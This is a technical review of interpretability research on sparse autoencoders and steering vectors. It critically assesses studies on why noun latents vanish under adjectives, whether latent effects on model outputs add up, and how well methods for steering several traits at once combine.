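Bolik and colleagues then checked whether the lost latents had been active at earlier layers of the same run. They applied the autoencoder from the layer where the loss occurred to the activations of all earlier layers. They also looked at each lost latent's score before the autoencoder applies its threshold. They called a score near zero if it lay between −θ and θ, and negative if it was below −θ, where θ is the latent's learned threshold, or 0.1 if the autoencoder didn't learn one. The table shows the results with one adjective.

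| Models | Lost latents active at an earlier layer | Scores of those latents at the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (five sizes) | about 50–80% in middle layers, fewer before and after | mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 | about 50–80% in middle layers, fewer before and after | neither group is large |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 40% throughout | far more near zero than negative |
| Mistral-7B | about 80%, in the few layers available | almost all negative |

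In the Gemma models, latents that had been active at an earlier layer had usually been active at the noun. Bolik and colleagues infer that the model still uses many of the lost latents, and that looking at a single layer misses this. That is plausible, but a latent at a later layer has more earlier layers at which it could have been active. It would help to know how often latents that were inactive for both phrases had been active at an earlier layer.

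The researchers read the near-zero scores as a sign that the latents were removed rather than actively suppressed. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun. But "near zero" includes latents that fell just below their threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a latent's score falls from 1.1 to 0.9, it counts as lost even though it keeps more than 80 per cent of its score.

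The differences between models may also come partly from their autoencoders. In the one for Mistral, any positive score makes a latent active, so a lost latent counts as near zero if its score is between −0.1 and 0, and as negative if its score is lower. The GPT-2 autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents, so a lost latent can still have a clearly positive score, in which case it counts as neither near zero nor negative.

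As Bolik and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents can satisfy the union prediction only if the adjective adds no new latents. If exactly 32 latents are active for "shovel" and "yellow" adds eight new ones, eight of the original ones must become inactive, a loss of 25 per cent however the model represents yellow shovels. The GPT-2 results are therefore not evidence against union in the model. The autoencoders for Gemma and Mistral don't fix the number of active latents for each input, so their losses need another explanation.

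### Interference and absorption

One possible explanation is interference, since the latents' vectors overlap. If the vector for "yellow" points slightly away from the one for "garden tool", adding it lowers the score for "garden tool", perhaps below the threshold.

Bolik and colleagues simulated this interference by adding up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent vectors to the activation of the bare noun. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, adding positive amounts removed about as many latents as real adjectives did, but the simulated losses did not grow with depth as the real ones do. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the simulation caused large losses even when the amounts were negative. Since the real losses were similar in all the models, they conclude that interference contributes but is unlikely to be the main cause.

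However, the simulation is a rough substitute for an adjective. The researchers scaled the added vector to the length of the original activation, and its directions were unrelated to colour or size. Adding the vectors of the latents that "yellow" activates would be a better test and might give a different pattern across the layers.

The other possible explanation is absorption, because a latent for yellow shovels, or for coloured tools, could replace the one for shovels. The Gemma autoencoders are *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. They contain nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages its latents to stay general. If absorption were the main cause, Gemma's losses should look different from those of the other models. They look much the same, so Bolik and colleagues think absorption is at most part of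 the explanation.

This argument is indirect because it compares different autoencoders on different models. The Matryoshka design also reduces the problem without removing it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant or composed. It would be more direct to use the method Chanin and colleagues used for "short" to check whether the latents that appear with "yellow shovel" contain the "shovel" direction, and whether the model relies on that direction.

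### The model or the dictionary

The latents are lost either because the model doesn't compose "yellow" and "shovel" by union, or because it does and the dictionary doesn't capture this accurately.

The first has some support. Houghton and colleagues found an interaction between words and their grammatical classes that grew through the layers, as the loss of latents does, and adjectives might change nouns in a similar way. But the interaction accounted for at most a quarter of the structure due to words and classes, and the share of latents lost is a poor measure of an interaction's size.

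*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that dictionaries misreport additive activations. The researchers generated exactly additive activations and held some combinations of concepts out of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably recover the concepts in those combinations. The researchers then replaced the part that chooses the active latents with a slower method that solves for them separately on each input, but this hardly helped when the dictionary stayed the same. With the true dictionary, the slower method let a simple classifier detect a chosen concept in the new combinations with about 97 per cent accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. The main problem was therefore that the autoencoders had learned the wrong vectors.

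Bolik and colleagues' autoencoders did much better on artificial data, probably because all combinations could occur in training and because the union test doesn't compare the learned vectors with the true ones. Yellow shovels are rare in ordinary text, so the held-out test may be the closer comparison. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not try it on real text because they lacked a suitable benchmark.

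An experiment with pictures suggests that the latents most closely tied to a concept may be more stable than the average latent. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of birds to change one property, such as making a plain breast spotted. They had already used labelled photographs to find a small group of latents that matched each property. The latents for the changed property tended to respond in the expected direction, while those for the other properties remained stable. But in one common type of autoencoder, the responses became much less reliable as the dictionary grew, even though the latents matched the labels better. A similar test for shovels would first find the latents that identify shovels across many sentences, then count how many of those stop activating when the shovel is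 yellow.

The dictionary probably causes a substantial part of the loss, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. The experiment shows that missing "shovel" latents are poor evidence that the model no longer represents a shovel. Even if all the latents stayed active, their strengths could change, and, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out, their effects on the model's output might not add up.

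To separate the two explanations, one could give the autoencoder an artificial "yellow shovel" activation that is additive by construction. This would be the activation for "yellow bucket" minus the one for "bucket" plus the one for "shovel", all measured at the noun. If the autoencoder loses as many "shovel" latents on the artificial activation as on the real one, the loss doesn't require any interaction in the model. If it loses far fewer, the real activation must differ from the additive prediction in a way that affects which latents are active.

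## Whether the effects of several features on behaviour add up

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up the vectors of its latents. The effects of those latents on the model's output need not add up, because later layers are non-linear. Suppose latents A and B each add 1 to the input of a unit in a later layer, and the unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. The output is 0 with either latent alone but 1 with both, although the separate effects sum to 0.

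Researchers often measure the effects of latents one at a time and then use several together to explain or steer a model. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests how well these individual effects predict the combined effect.

### The additivity residual

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 latents that were most active at one word position and removed random subsets of them. To remove a latent, they subtracted its vector, multiplied by its strength, from the activation. They left everything else in place, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gave the model's normal activation. The response was a single number from the model's output, such as the score for the correct form of a verb minus the score for the wrong one. (These scores are called logits, and the model converts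 them into probabilities for the next word.)

Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets. The researchers tried 384 of them per prompt, keeping each latent with probability one half. They fitted a formula to 256 of the results and tested it on the other 128:

predicted response = constant + sum of the effects of the latents kept

A second formula also included a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents, applied only when both latents in the pair were kept. The *additivity residual* is the first formula's mean squared error on the held-out subsets, divided by the variance of the response. It is 0 if the effects add up perfectly and 1 if the formula does no better than always predicting the average response.

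With two latents there are only four subsets, and one can work out the residual by hand:

| Response | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Additivity residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| effects add up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| needs at least one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| needs exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the unit described above. Its outputs have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The best additive fit gives each latent an effect of 0.5 and predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. Adding a pair term would remove the error.

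The fitted effect of 0.5 is an average, since A does nothing without B and adds 1 with it. Removing either latent alone from the intact model gives a different estimate, since it lowers the output by 1. Adding these two reductions predicts a reduction of 2, but removing both latents lowers the output by only 1. A small residual means that some set of individual effects predicts the combinations well, but those effects may differ from the ones measured by single removals.

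### How large the interactions are

The main experiments covered six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, such as copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. Extra layers and four smaller models brought the total to 57 settings, and the typical residual was above zero in every one. That alone proves little, because the residual can't be negative and almost any non-linear network would give a value above zero. When the researchers replaced the response with a linear readout of the edited activation, the residual fell to about a ten-trillionth or less, so the interactions are at least not rounding errors.

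Most of the residuals are small. At the main layer tested in each of the three larger models, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so individual effects explained about 92 to 98 per cent of the variance. Earlier layers often had larger residuals, up to 0.32 for comparing numbers at layer 8 of Llama. The residual was smaller at the late layer than at the early one in eight of nine comparisons, whereas the interaction that Houghton and colleagues found in activations grows with depth. These results are compatible because interaction in an activation reflects the layers that have already run, while interaction in the effects comes from the layers still to run, and fewer of those remain after a late layer.

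Adding terms for pairs of latents accounted for much of what the individual effects missed. Ma and colleagues measured how well each formula ranked the held-out subsets by their responses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.9782 for individual effects and 0.9959 with pairs, and pairs helped in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The improvement didn't come just from having 120 more coefficients, because 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three latents did worse in every case. The practical gain was small. When the individual effects were used to pick the held-out subset with the highest response, the chosen subset fell short of the best by an average of 2.7 per cent of the range between the best and the worst. With pairs, the shortfall was 0.5 per cent.

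A simple property of smooth curves may explain why pairs are enough for most purposes. If the response bends gently, it depends on the total change partly through its square, and

(a + b + c)² = a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2ac + 2bc

The squared terms belong to the individual effects, and every other quadratic term involves a pair of features. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) similarly reports that a quadratic term causes most of the error in a common shortcut, which predicts the effect of an edit from the slope of the response. If quadratic terms also explain the residual here, smaller edits should interact less. Halving every edit would halve the individual effects but quarter the pair effects, which would reduce the residual to about a quarter of its size. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

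### The rotation control

A low residual could mean that the autoencoder has found parts that the model processes separately. Or it could mean that the later layers are nearly linear over the range tested, in which case any way of dividing up the activation would give a low residual. To distinguish these, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same directions and have the same sum. With three contributions a, b and c, one such set of mixtures is

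(2b + 2c − a)/3, (2a + 2c − b)/3, (2a + 2b − c)/3

The learned latents had a lower median residual than these rotations in all 18 comparisons. The gap was widest in Mistral, where the latents' median residual was 0.0218 against the rotations' 0.1196 for verb agreement, and 0.0243 against 0.1411 for pronouns. But in the same model, the two were nearly equal for comparing numbers, at 0.0646 and 0.0656.

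Such a control matters because random components can do surprisingly well in this field. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values, or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Without the rotations, we could not tell from a residual of 0.02 whether the learned latents are special.

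A random removal has the same average squared length with the mixtures as with the original contributions, so the rotations don't do worse just because they disturb the activation more. But they do disturb it in a stranger way. Removing only the first mixture above leaves b and c at a third of their strength and raises a to four thirds, while removing ordinary latents never makes any of them stronger. Mixing also spreads the effect of a dominant latent across several mixtures. If the response depends on only one latent, the effects of removals add up however non-linear the later layers are, because that latent is either present or absent. After mixing, it can be present at many different strengths, and the same non-linearity produces interactions between the mixtures. The rotation result therefore shows that the learned latents give a simpler account of these removals, but not that each latent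 stands for a separate concept.

### Why adding directions composes worse

The effects of steering were much less additive. Ma and colleagues used 16 directions from the method in *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which looks for latents whose activity correlates with correct answers. They added each of 1,024 subsets of these directions to Llama's activations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice exam questions.

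| Formula | Variance left unexplained | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| With pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

In a smaller sample of subsets, the residual was 0.26 for six directions and 0.78 for all 16. Results also varied widely between subjects. Individual effects left 22 per cent of the variance unexplained in engineering and 92 per cent in chemistry. In five of the 14 subjects, adding pair terms to the formula made its predictions for held-out subsets worse, probably because the extra terms fitted noise in the sample.

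This experiment does not establish that contributions already present in a model compose well and added ones badly, because it also differs from the removals in other ways. Each direction goes into a different layer, so a change at layer 12 alters the activations to which the model adds the directions at layers 14 and above. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that adding vectors at several layers can compound the disturbance.

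The response also differs, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the correct option scores 1 point below the best wrong one, and each of two directions raises the correct option's score by 0.6. Neither direction alone changes the answer, but both together do, because they add 1.2 points. This is the "needs both" row in the table above, with a residual of a third, even though the effects on the score add exactly. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these jumps, but they can still dominate when steering has little overall effect. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues raised accuracy on the same exam only from 30.4 to 30.9 per cent with one latent per layer.

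Another possible reason is that steering pushes activations outside their usual range. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost certainly no prompt could produce a given steered activation. This can't explain the difference by itself, because their proof relies on there being far fewer prompts than possible activations, so it presumably applies to removals too. How far an edit moves an activation seems to matter more than whether some prompt could produce exactly the same state.

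*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes how later parts of a model compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Effects can still add up when this happens. If a later component always cancels 30 per cent of any change, each separate effect shrinks by 30 per cent, and so does their sum. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the one or two neurons that carried most of a model's judgement of whether a statement was true. Within the neurons' natural range, most of the later components they tested responded roughly linearly, either opposing the signal or passing it on. Well beyond that range, the response levelled off. Two changes that each produce a linear response may therefore be large enough together to reach the level where the response flattens, which makes their joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate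 effects. But even within the natural range, in models with two such neurons, small disturbances to both changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone.

Large pushes can also interact in the opposite direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three latents in the small model Qwen3-1.7B by subtracting their vectors at every word position. The latents seemed to stand for philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe intact, but suppressing all three turned recipes into sentence templates filled with placeholders. The combined change was nearly twice as long as each separate one, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but random changes that disturbed the activations just as much rarely had this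 effect. A strict test found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs when the three latents were suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The three vectors were nearly perpendicular, so perpendicular vectors don't guarantee additive effects either.

Steering with more latents may also bring in weaker ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that success levelled off or fell, instead of rising steadily, as researchers used more of the top-ranked latents. To test whether adding directions is worse than removing them, researchers would have to add them at a single layer, in amounts as large as the removals, and measure the same scores.

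### Latents and named concepts

The additivity residual describes particular latents, prompts and responses. It doesn't directly measure whether the effect of "yellow shovel" is the sum of the effects of "yellow" and "shovel". If the dictionary has a latent for yellow shovels, that latent's whole effect counts as an individual effect. A dictionary full of composed latents could therefore have a low residual even if the concepts interact strongly.

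The choice of prompt also matters. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) compared the latents for a request with those for altered versions of it. In all 27 autoencoders tested, adding context or changing the format moved the latents more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. The 16 most active latents may therefore differ between two versions of one question. The same latent may also act differently from one prompt to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering effects can vary between inputs and sometimes oppose the intended direction. In the removal experiments, Ma and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each prompt, so a latent's effect could be perfectly additive within every prompt and still differ between prompts.

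Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied units closer to the concepts people name in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They found groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active together for a country, such as China, or for a relation, such as "capital of". When the prompt asked for China's capital and they switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered "Abuja". When they also changed the relation from capital to language, it gave the language of Nigeria.

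| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb forms | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two changes failed independently, both would succeed together in about 89 per cent of cases for countries and 74 per cent for translation. The country groups therefore combine about as well as expected from their separate success rates, and the translation groups somewhat worse. For verbs, the main problem is that changing the relation alone usually failed. Success rates are a coarse measure, though, because a strong intervention can produce the right answer even if the underlying effects don't add up.

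### Interactions built into the decoder

Polynomial autoencoders change the dictionary instead of the test. The PolySAE design by Koromilas and colleagues describes an activation with two active latents as

constant + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂b₁₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of the latents, a₁ and a₂ are their vectors, and b₁₂ is a vector for the pair. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE therefore builds all of the pair vectors from a few dozen shared directions, which adds only about 3 per cent to the autoencoder's size in GPT-2. The researchers had a language model judge how well 70,000 of the learned interactions matched the combined meaning of their two latents. About 12 per cent scored above 0.9 out of 1, so clear compositions such as Starbucks are a minority.

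In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) multiply at an earlier step. They use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation itself, not products of other latents, and report lower reconstruction error in language models.

Both designs describe how features interact within an activation, while the additivity residual measures how they interact when the model uses that activation. Even if a decoder captured the first kind of interaction perfectly, the later layers would still produce the second. PolySAE's latents would fail to add even before those layers, because removing "star" also sets its product with "coffee" to zero, which deletes the Starbucks vector.

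## Steering towards two traits at once, and whether angles predict success

To steer a model towards a trait such as conciseness, researchers often compute a concept vector from examples with and without the trait instead of searching a dictionary for a suitable latent. The simplest way to steer towards two traits at once is to compute a separate vector for each, add both vectors while the model writes, and check whether the text shows both traits.

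In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered models towards a language and conciseness at once. Their German vector was the average activation on German sentences minus the average on English ones. Their conciseness vector came from comparing activations on prompts with and without an added instruction such as "Be concise". They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it at a layer where it worked well alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they used layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness.

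### Amplification and cancellation

Two vectors that aren't at right angles can strengthen or weaken each other. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured the cosines between vectors for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic" and −0.45 between "concise" and "expert".

If all the vectors are scaled to length 1 and the first vector of a pair is (1, 0), a second vector with a cosine of 0.46 is (0.46, 0.89), and the sum is (1.46, 0.89). The readout of this sum on either vector is 1.46, so the sum pushes each trait 46 per cent more than that trait's vector would alone. With a cosine of −0.45, the second vector is (−0.45, 0.89), the sum is (0.55, 0.89), and each readout is 0.55. For any cosine c, both readouts are 1 + c and the length of the sum is √(2 + 2c).

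| Cosine | Length of the sum | Readout on each vector | Length needed for readouts of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.91 |

Greater strength can make up for the cancellation, but "concise" and "expert" then need a longer edit than two vectors at right angles, as the last column shows. Longer edits are more likely to make the text incoherent.

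Unequal lengths cause a separate problem. Among the personality trait vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues studied, the longest at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with that length ratio are at right angles, their sum points only 20 degrees away from the longer one, so the shorter one has little effect on the direction. Scaling the vectors to equal length removes this problem but not the cancellation.

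These readouts rest on the assumption that later layers read each trait along its own steering vector. But as the first section explained, a probe for one feature can lie at right angles to the vectors of the others. A "concise" probe at right angles to the "expert" vector would give the concise vector a readout of 0.89. The readout would also be 0.89 if the cosine were 0.46. The overlap would reduce the signal by about a tenth, without amplifying or cancelling either trait. The cosine between two steering vectors therefore predicts interference only if the model doesn't separate the traits this well.

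### What addition achieves

Kang and colleagues steered four models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, towards short answers in nine languages other than English. Their score combined how often the answer was in the right language, how much shorter it was than an unsteered answer, and how relevant it was. Steering's average score was generally lower than that of a prompt asking for a brief answer in the language, and the results varied considerably between languages. One example they list as a success responds to a question about how vaccination works and what herd immunity is. The steered answer is short and in German, but it doesn't explain herd immunity.

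They conclude that adding the vectors works reliably when each is applied at the right layer and strength. For language and conciseness, the results support only the weaker claim that it works for some languages and models.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found larger problems when they tested 36 preferences about writing style, such as a formal tone, rhymes or emojis. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most clearly while keeping coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then combined pairs of traits in four ways. Orthogonalising removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first. Another method applies the two vectors at different layers, similar to Kang and colleagues' method. The tuned mean multiplies each vector by its own strength and averages the results. The unit-norm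 mean scales both vectors to length 1, averages them and applies a single strength.

The table shows how much less clearly, in points out of 100, each trait appeared when the model was steered towards both traits than towards that trait alone. It also shows how coherent the text was.

| Method | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
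| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit-norm mean, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit-norm mean, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and only the unit-norm mean kept the text coherent. The first three methods are identical whenever the two traits have different best layers, which may explain their similar results.

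Part of the loss comes from the size of the combined push. The researchers had already chosen the strongest setting that kept the text coherent for each trait alone. Two pushes of equal length at right angles add up to one 1.41 times as long, which may be too much even if the traits don't conflict. Averaging avoids this, but it gives each of two traits half the push and each of four traits a quarter. This fits what happened when Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four traits in emails and summaries. With the unit-norm mean, the text became more coherent as they added traits, but the traits became less visible. With four traits, most methods produced text that no longer expressed them at all. The researchers suggest that the strength would have to increase with the number of traits.

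The failure of orthogonalising is only weak evidence that right angles don't help. Orthogonalising stops the second vector from affecting the readout of the first, but the first still affects the readout of the second. For "concise" and "expert", it would change the readouts from 0.55 each to 1 for the first trait and 0.35 for the second. Two traits whose vectors are naturally at right angles would each have a readout of 1.

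### Rotation instead of addition

Ghasemi and colleagues rotate activations instead of adding vectors to them. They split each activation into the part inside the subspace spanned by all the chosen traits' directions and the rest, which they leave unchanged. If the part inside the subspace points away from any of the traits, they turn it towards those traits without changing its length. For example, suppose two traits lie along the two axes and the part inside the subspace is (−3, −4). It points away from both traits, so the rotation turns it to (3, 4), which also has length 5. An optional push after the rotation strengthens traits that are only weakly present.

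A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 10 for each target trait. The table shows the average ratings for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Target | Unsteered | Added vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 |
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| One personality trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| Two personality traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
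| Three personality traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

(The unsteered averages should hardly depend on the number of traits, because they cover every combination of the same five. The judge probably rates more generously when it scores several traits at once, so it is safer to compare methods within a row.)

For two tones, rotation raised the rating by 0.88 points, slightly more than addition's 0.66. For three tones, addition was slightly ahead in the two larger models. Rotation had a clearer advantage for personality traits, which included humour, empathy and deception. But rotation acts at every layer and addition at only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotating.

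For "concise" and "expert", which have a cosine of −0.45, rotation raised the rating for "concise" only from 5.75 to 6.38 and the rating for "expert" only from 7.50 to 7.69. Averaging two separate rotations did almost as well, with ratings of 6.13 and 7.69. Ghasemi and colleagues don't report results for plain addition on this pair, so we don't know whether the predicted cancellation occurs.

### A learned way of combining

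In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) steer a model with artificial words placed after the prompt. For each behaviour, such as answering in French or in 10 to 50 words, they train a new input vector until the model responds to it as it would to the written instruction. They then freeze these vectors and train one more, which goes between two of them and acts as "and". A program can check whether a response shows each of the 15 behaviours.

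The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every condition. Each combination includes at least one behaviour that the researchers had not used to train the "and" vector.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Trained "and" vector | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour vectors without "and" | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Summed activation vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |

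The very poor result for addition in the last row is weak evidence about combining. The answers had an average quality of 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the steering had broken the model's output altogether. Activation vectors also do much worse than instructions on exact requirements such as word counts, even when researchers use them one at a time. Grading each answer as pass or fail can hide partial effects, as in the experiment with 16 steering directions in the previous section.

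The "and" vector worked better when training kept it at right angles to the behaviour vectors. In Qwen3-4B, this raised success on new pairs from 55.2 to 70.8 per cent when training started from the ordinary word "and", but only from 66.9 to 69.1 per cent when it started from zero. The angle here is between the "and" vector and the behaviour vectors, whereas the tone example concerned the angles among the vectors being combined.

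### Conceptors, and why AND can be nearly empty

A *conceptor* represents a concept by a weight between 0 and 1 for each of many directions, instead of by a single direction. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compute one from activations on texts at both poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences for sentiment:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

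The matrix R records how far the activations extend in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting called the aperture. If the activations' average squared component along one of R's main directions is s, that direction gets a weight of s/(s + a⁻²). With a = 1, a direction with s = 9 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with s = 0.11 gets about 0.1. To steer, the researchers multiply the activation by C, which largely keeps its components in heavily weighted directions and shrinks the others.

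Conceptors can be combined with logical operations. NOT A is I − A, and A AND B is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. A OR B is defined as NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). If two conceptors have the same main directions, these formulas apply to the weights in each direction separately. If the weights in a direction are p and q, AND gives 1/(1/p + 1/q − 1).

| Direction | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
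| used by both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| used by A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| used by B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

AND keeps only the directions that both concepts use. If the concepts barely overlap, no direction resembles the one in the first row, and AND has no weight above 0.10.

This also makes AND a poor tool for producing text with both properties. In the first section's example, "red" added (1, 0), "square" added (0, 1), and a red square was at (1, 1). The two concepts share no direction, so AND would delete most of the red square's activation, while OR would keep it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and AND NOT but did not test OR.

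Each multiple-choice question had one option that reflected both concepts, two that reflected one concept each, and one that reflected neither. The overlap score compares the ten main directions of each concept, from 0 for right angles to 1 for identical subspaces. For political leaning and sentiment, which had an overlap of 0.19, AND raised the probability of the "both" option from 0.26 to 0.32 in Gemma-2-2B, but the model didn't choose that option more often. For views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, which had an overlap of 0.50, the probability rose from 0.29 to 0.34.

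Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that AND works better for concepts that overlap. This follows from the formula, but their results hardly support it, because the probability rose about as much for the pair with little overlap. AND NOT had a clearer effect. When they kept the concept of abortion and suppressed the concept of LGBTQ rights, the probability of the option about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of the option about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

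Even the overlap of 0.19 may overstate how much political leaning and sentiment have in common. Activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, and the researchers compute R without subtracting the average activation. If the direction of that average is among the ten main directions of both concepts, it alone adds 0.1 to the overlap.

### Do angles predict success?

AND needs overlapping concepts, but Kang and colleagues suspect that addition needs vectors at right angles. They call their evidence preliminary. Their language and conciseness vectors are nearly at right angles at most depths. In late layers the cosine is slightly positive, and they suggest that this overlap makes the combination less reliable. However, they added the vectors in early and middle layers, so the late-layer cosine doesn't describe the vectors they used. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the angle can also change a lot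 with depth, with the same two tones almost at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested a similar idea on a larger scale, using models that nobody was steering. They tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong from its activations for the separate parts. Their measure is called *compositional interference*. For n features with vectors a₁ to aₙ, it is

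the largest value, over all features i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum runs over all the other features j. Suppose that three features have cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with each other. The sums for the three features are then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, so the interference is 0.9/3 = 0.3. For two features it is half the absolute cosine. The two pairs of tones above would therefore score almost the same, because the absolute value treats amplification and cancellation alike.

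A model can in theory recover features whose vectors overlap, as discussed in the first section. But Lu and colleagues argue that real models read their activations imperfectly, which makes overlapping features harder to recover.

One test used two-step questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" The parts are the author of *1984* and the birth year of George Orwell. The researchers kept only questions for which the model knew both parts. From each part's activation, they subtracted the average of its group, such as questions of the same type. They computed the interference between the two resulting activations and ranked the questions by it. The ranking score in the table is 1 if every question the model got wrong ranks above every question it got right. A random ranking scores about the same as the failure rate.

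| Model | Failure rate | Ranking score | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.21 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.21 |

Interference only weakly predicts failures on individual questions, with a correlation of −0.21 that accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. Lu and colleagues report correlations of around 0.9 after sorting the questions into bins by interference, but averaging within bins removes most of the variation that makes single questions hard to predict.

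The prediction also depends on subtracting the group averages. Without this step, the ranking score in Llama fell to 0.778, slightly below that of a random ranking, and the correlation became positive. The method also needs a few combined questions, because it uses a tenth of them to choose the layer.

In another test, they predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages by measuring how much the activation for the English version of a question overlapped with a subspace for the target language. In Llama-3.2-3B, ranking questions by this overlap beat a random ranking in all ten languages, by 0.06 (Korean) to 0.20 (Dutch). In two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model can recall facts in Chinese without going through English. The researchers proposed this plausible explanation after seeing the result.

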